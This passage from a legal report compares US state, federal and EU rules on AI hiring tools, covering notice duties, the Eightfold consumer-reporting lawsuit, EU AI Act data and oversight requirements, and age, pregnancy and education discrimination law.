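From October 2027, an employer must notify applicants in writing before making a decision in which software is a substantial factor. The notice must state the software's name and purpose, what personal data it will analyse, where the data came from and how the software will assess the applicant. Unlike in Colorado, applicants get no explanation after a rejection and no right to human review. The duty applies to employers who "deploy" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the act defines deploying as putting a tool into use. An employer could argue that a tool introduced before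 that date is exempt, although that would defeat much of the law's purpose.

The change to discrimination law has applied since October 1, 2026. An employer can't defend itself against a complaint by saying that software made the decision. As in California, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider the employer's anti-bias testing, but the act doesn't require any. These provisions are in a paragraph of the statute that lists age and sex among other characteristics. They don't mention the separate paragraph on pregnancy, so a pregnant applicant who wanted to rely on them would probably have to claim sex discrimination. Both paragraphs cover recruiters' decisions as well as software's.

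Connecticut, since 2021, and Colorado, since 2024, have generally barred employers from asking for an applicant's date of birth or graduation dates on an initial application. This removes two strong signals of age from the form but, as in the Workday case, makes it harder to check a tool for age bias. Neither state requires employers to collect ages separately for testing.

### Federal attempts to override the states

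Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. Another order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's original act for criticism. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* says the order complicates companies' efforts to work out which rules will last.

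A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. Illinois and California built their rules into such laws, which puts them in a stronger position than a state with a separate AI statute. Their disparate-impact provisions on race could still be at risk if a court accepted the administration's constitutional argument.

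### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

Applicants have also sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that does not concern discrimination and is best known for letting people check their credit records. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers, in a California state court. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) relies mainly on the act. The case later moved to federal court.

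According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint alleges that Eightfold compiled personal data on the plaintiffs without telling them or getting their consent. It also alleges that the software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads their applications. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* also reports the allegation that Eightfold collected data on more than a billion workers.

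The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its match score, which ranks candidates for a job, is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). A company is a consumer reporting agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports on them to others. A report counts as a consumer report if it bears on matters such as a person's character or personal characteristics and an employer will use it in hiring.

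If a court agreed, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining her score. Before rejecting her because of the score, the employer would have to give her a copy of it and a summary of her rights, and she could dispute any errors. For a wilful violation, each person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, so the total in a class action can be large.

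Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it sells software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the law doesn't cover software for analysing information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). This argument is strongest for a tool that reads only the résumé an applicant submitted and weaker if the vendor adds information from elsewhere, so the allegation about data collection matters. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that some worker scores could be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. No ruling on Eightfold's motion appears to have been published.

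A win for the plaintiffs under the consumer-reporting law would give applicants access to their own scores, which the people suing Workday have lacked. An older applicant could get hers without proving a disparity. A win would not establish that any tool was biased, and the law would not help someone whom a recruiter had rejected after reading only her application.

### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

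The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the act's preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women and certain age groups, among others.

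Under the EU's AI Act, a tool that only does a narrow or preparatory task can avoid the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as likely performance at work, so software that scores résumés will nearly always count as profiling. The act doesn't treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it wouldn't cover iTutorGroup's alleged age cutoff, but EU equality law would.

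The EU duties on training data address the problem of earlier human rejections more directly than any US rule. A developer must document where its data came from and how they were collected. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them and identify gaps in the data. If a model were trained only on the 50 people the insurer hired out of 1,000 applicants, the developer would find it hard to defend the data as representative of applicants. If the training labels were the recruiters' decisions, a proper check for bias would have to include those decisions.

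These terms are open to interpretation. The act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and developers of hiring tools usually assess their own compliance. The act doesn't set a pass mark like the four-fifths benchmark or require developers to publish their results. It also doesn't protect a current applicant whom a recruiter rejects before the tool scores her.

Testing for bias can require sensitive data. EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin and health, including pregnancy. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other method would be effective and they follow strict safeguards. Data about age and education don't have that special status, so developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

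Employers have separate duties. They must assign oversight to competent people who can disregard or reverse the system's output and who know that people tend to trust it too much. They must tell applicants that they are using the system, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing one at the workplace. An applicant who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

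None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, postponed those for recruitment systems to December 2, 2027. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply weren't ready. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so some older tools may stay exempt for years. A ban on inferring people's emotions at work, which the European Commission reads as covering recruitment, has applied since February 2025.

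### Age, pregnancy and education in EU equality law

Until then, applicants in the EU depend mainly on older laws. The Employment Equality Directive of 2000 forbids age discrimination in selection and recruitment, and it protects people of any age. It covers indirect discrimination, the EU's close equivalent of disparate impact, and no one disputes that applicants can rely on this protection. But the directive lets governments permit even direct differences of treatment by age if they serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

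Pregnancy has stronger protection, because under *Dekker* an employer can't justify refusing to hire a pregnant applicant by the cost of employing her. Education isn't protected, so a rejected applicant who challenges a degree requirement must show that it disadvantages a protected group.

Terence Homer, a legal adviser to the British police, had no law degree. When he was about 62, his employer made one a condition of the top grade, and he couldn't have finished a degree part-time before retiring at 65. In 2012, when the UK was still in the EU, its Supreme Court held that the rule put people of his age at a particular disadvantage. It sent the case back for a tribunal to decide whether the employer could justify the rule. Homer wanted a higher grade rather than a new job, but the same reasoning could apply to an applicant.

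These laws apply to rejections by both recruiters and software at every stage of hiring, but evidence is again hard to get. An applicant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for a job at a German software company and was rejected both times without an interview. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Meister* (2012) that she had no right to know whom the company had hired or why. But it added that a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that refuses to explain a tool's score would run a similar risk.

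### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. One example in its preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. An employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The rule covers hand-written filters as well as trained models.

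A 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made it harder for employers to assume that they can avoid the rule on automated decisions by having a recruiter formally make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a score that largely determines which résumés recruiters open could count as an automated decision, although the Court was not considering recruitment.

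This right doesn't apply to a recruiter's own decision, but applicants can ask for a copy of the personal data an employer holds about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A recruiter's notes on an applicant would probably qualify too, so requesting her data is one of the few ways an applicant can find out why a person rejected her before any software was involved. She can complain to a regulator or claim compensation in court.

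### What developers and employers told the EU's rights agency

In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions, looked at how ready companies were for the AI Act. It interviewed developers, users and experts in several countries about systems in five areas, including employment. Many developers and users did not know how to systematically assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. They tended to think about data protection first, had some awareness of discrimination, and paid less attention to other rights.

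Many relied on human oversight to manage the risks. The agency considered that insufficient by itself. This is consistent with the University of Washington experiment, where people largely followed biased recommendations. The agency also warned that companies might use the exception for preparatory tasks as a loophole, and urged regulators to read it narrowly. A recruitment vendor could easily describe a ranking as mere preparation for a human decision.

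Interviews like these can reveal confusion but not how common it is. The agency didn't measure how often recruitment tools rejected older, pregnant or less-educated applicants.

### The regimes compared

In this table, "indirectly" means that an applicant can challenge an education requirement only through its effect on a protected group.

| Regime | Age | Pregnancy | Education | Duty to test | Remedy |
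|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | From 40; applicants' disparate-impact claims disputed | Yes | Indirectly | No | EEOC charge, then lawsuit |
| Illinois HB 3773 | From 40 | Yes | Indirectly | No | State agency or lawsuit |
| California regulations | From 40 | Yes | Indirectly | No, but testing counts as evidence | State agency or lawsuit |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice and review for all | Same | Same | No | Attorney general only |
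| Connecticut SB 5 | Yes | Yes, as sex or separately | Indirectly | No, but testing may count | Attorney general for notices; state commission or court for discrimination |
| EU AI Act | Developer's bias checks | Same | Indirectly | Yes, from December 2027 | Fines; explanation for applicant |
| EU equality directives | Any age | Yes | Indirectly | No | National courts |
| EU data protection rule | Applies to all | Same | Same | No | Human review, regulator or court |

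### Objections from employers and vendors

Cost was the main complaint about Colorado's original act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the act to drive companies away from the state. In the negotiations that followed, supporters of regulation gave up the duty to prevent discrimination. The notices that remain are fairly cheap to provide, but they leave each applicant to detect a disparity from only her own result. A bias test costs more, but a vendor could spread the cost over many customers.

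Vendors also object that they can't control how employers use their products. Colorado's law partly addresses this by making a developer liable for discrimination only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. But vendors often know far more than employers about the training data, so making employers solely responsible would put the duty on the party less able to find the fault. Colorado and Connecticut let companies withhold trade secrets but require them to disclose that they are doing so.

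A more serious objection is that these laws add requirements for software screening but not for human screening. An employer could avoid the notices required in Colorado and Connecticut by having recruiters read every résumé, even if the recruiters were more biased than the software. Discrimination law would still apply, but the employer wouldn't have to tell applicants how they were judged. Lawmakers could address this by requiring employers to record selection rates at every stage, whether a person or software made the decision. The 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC plans to end, come close to requiring this for race and sex.
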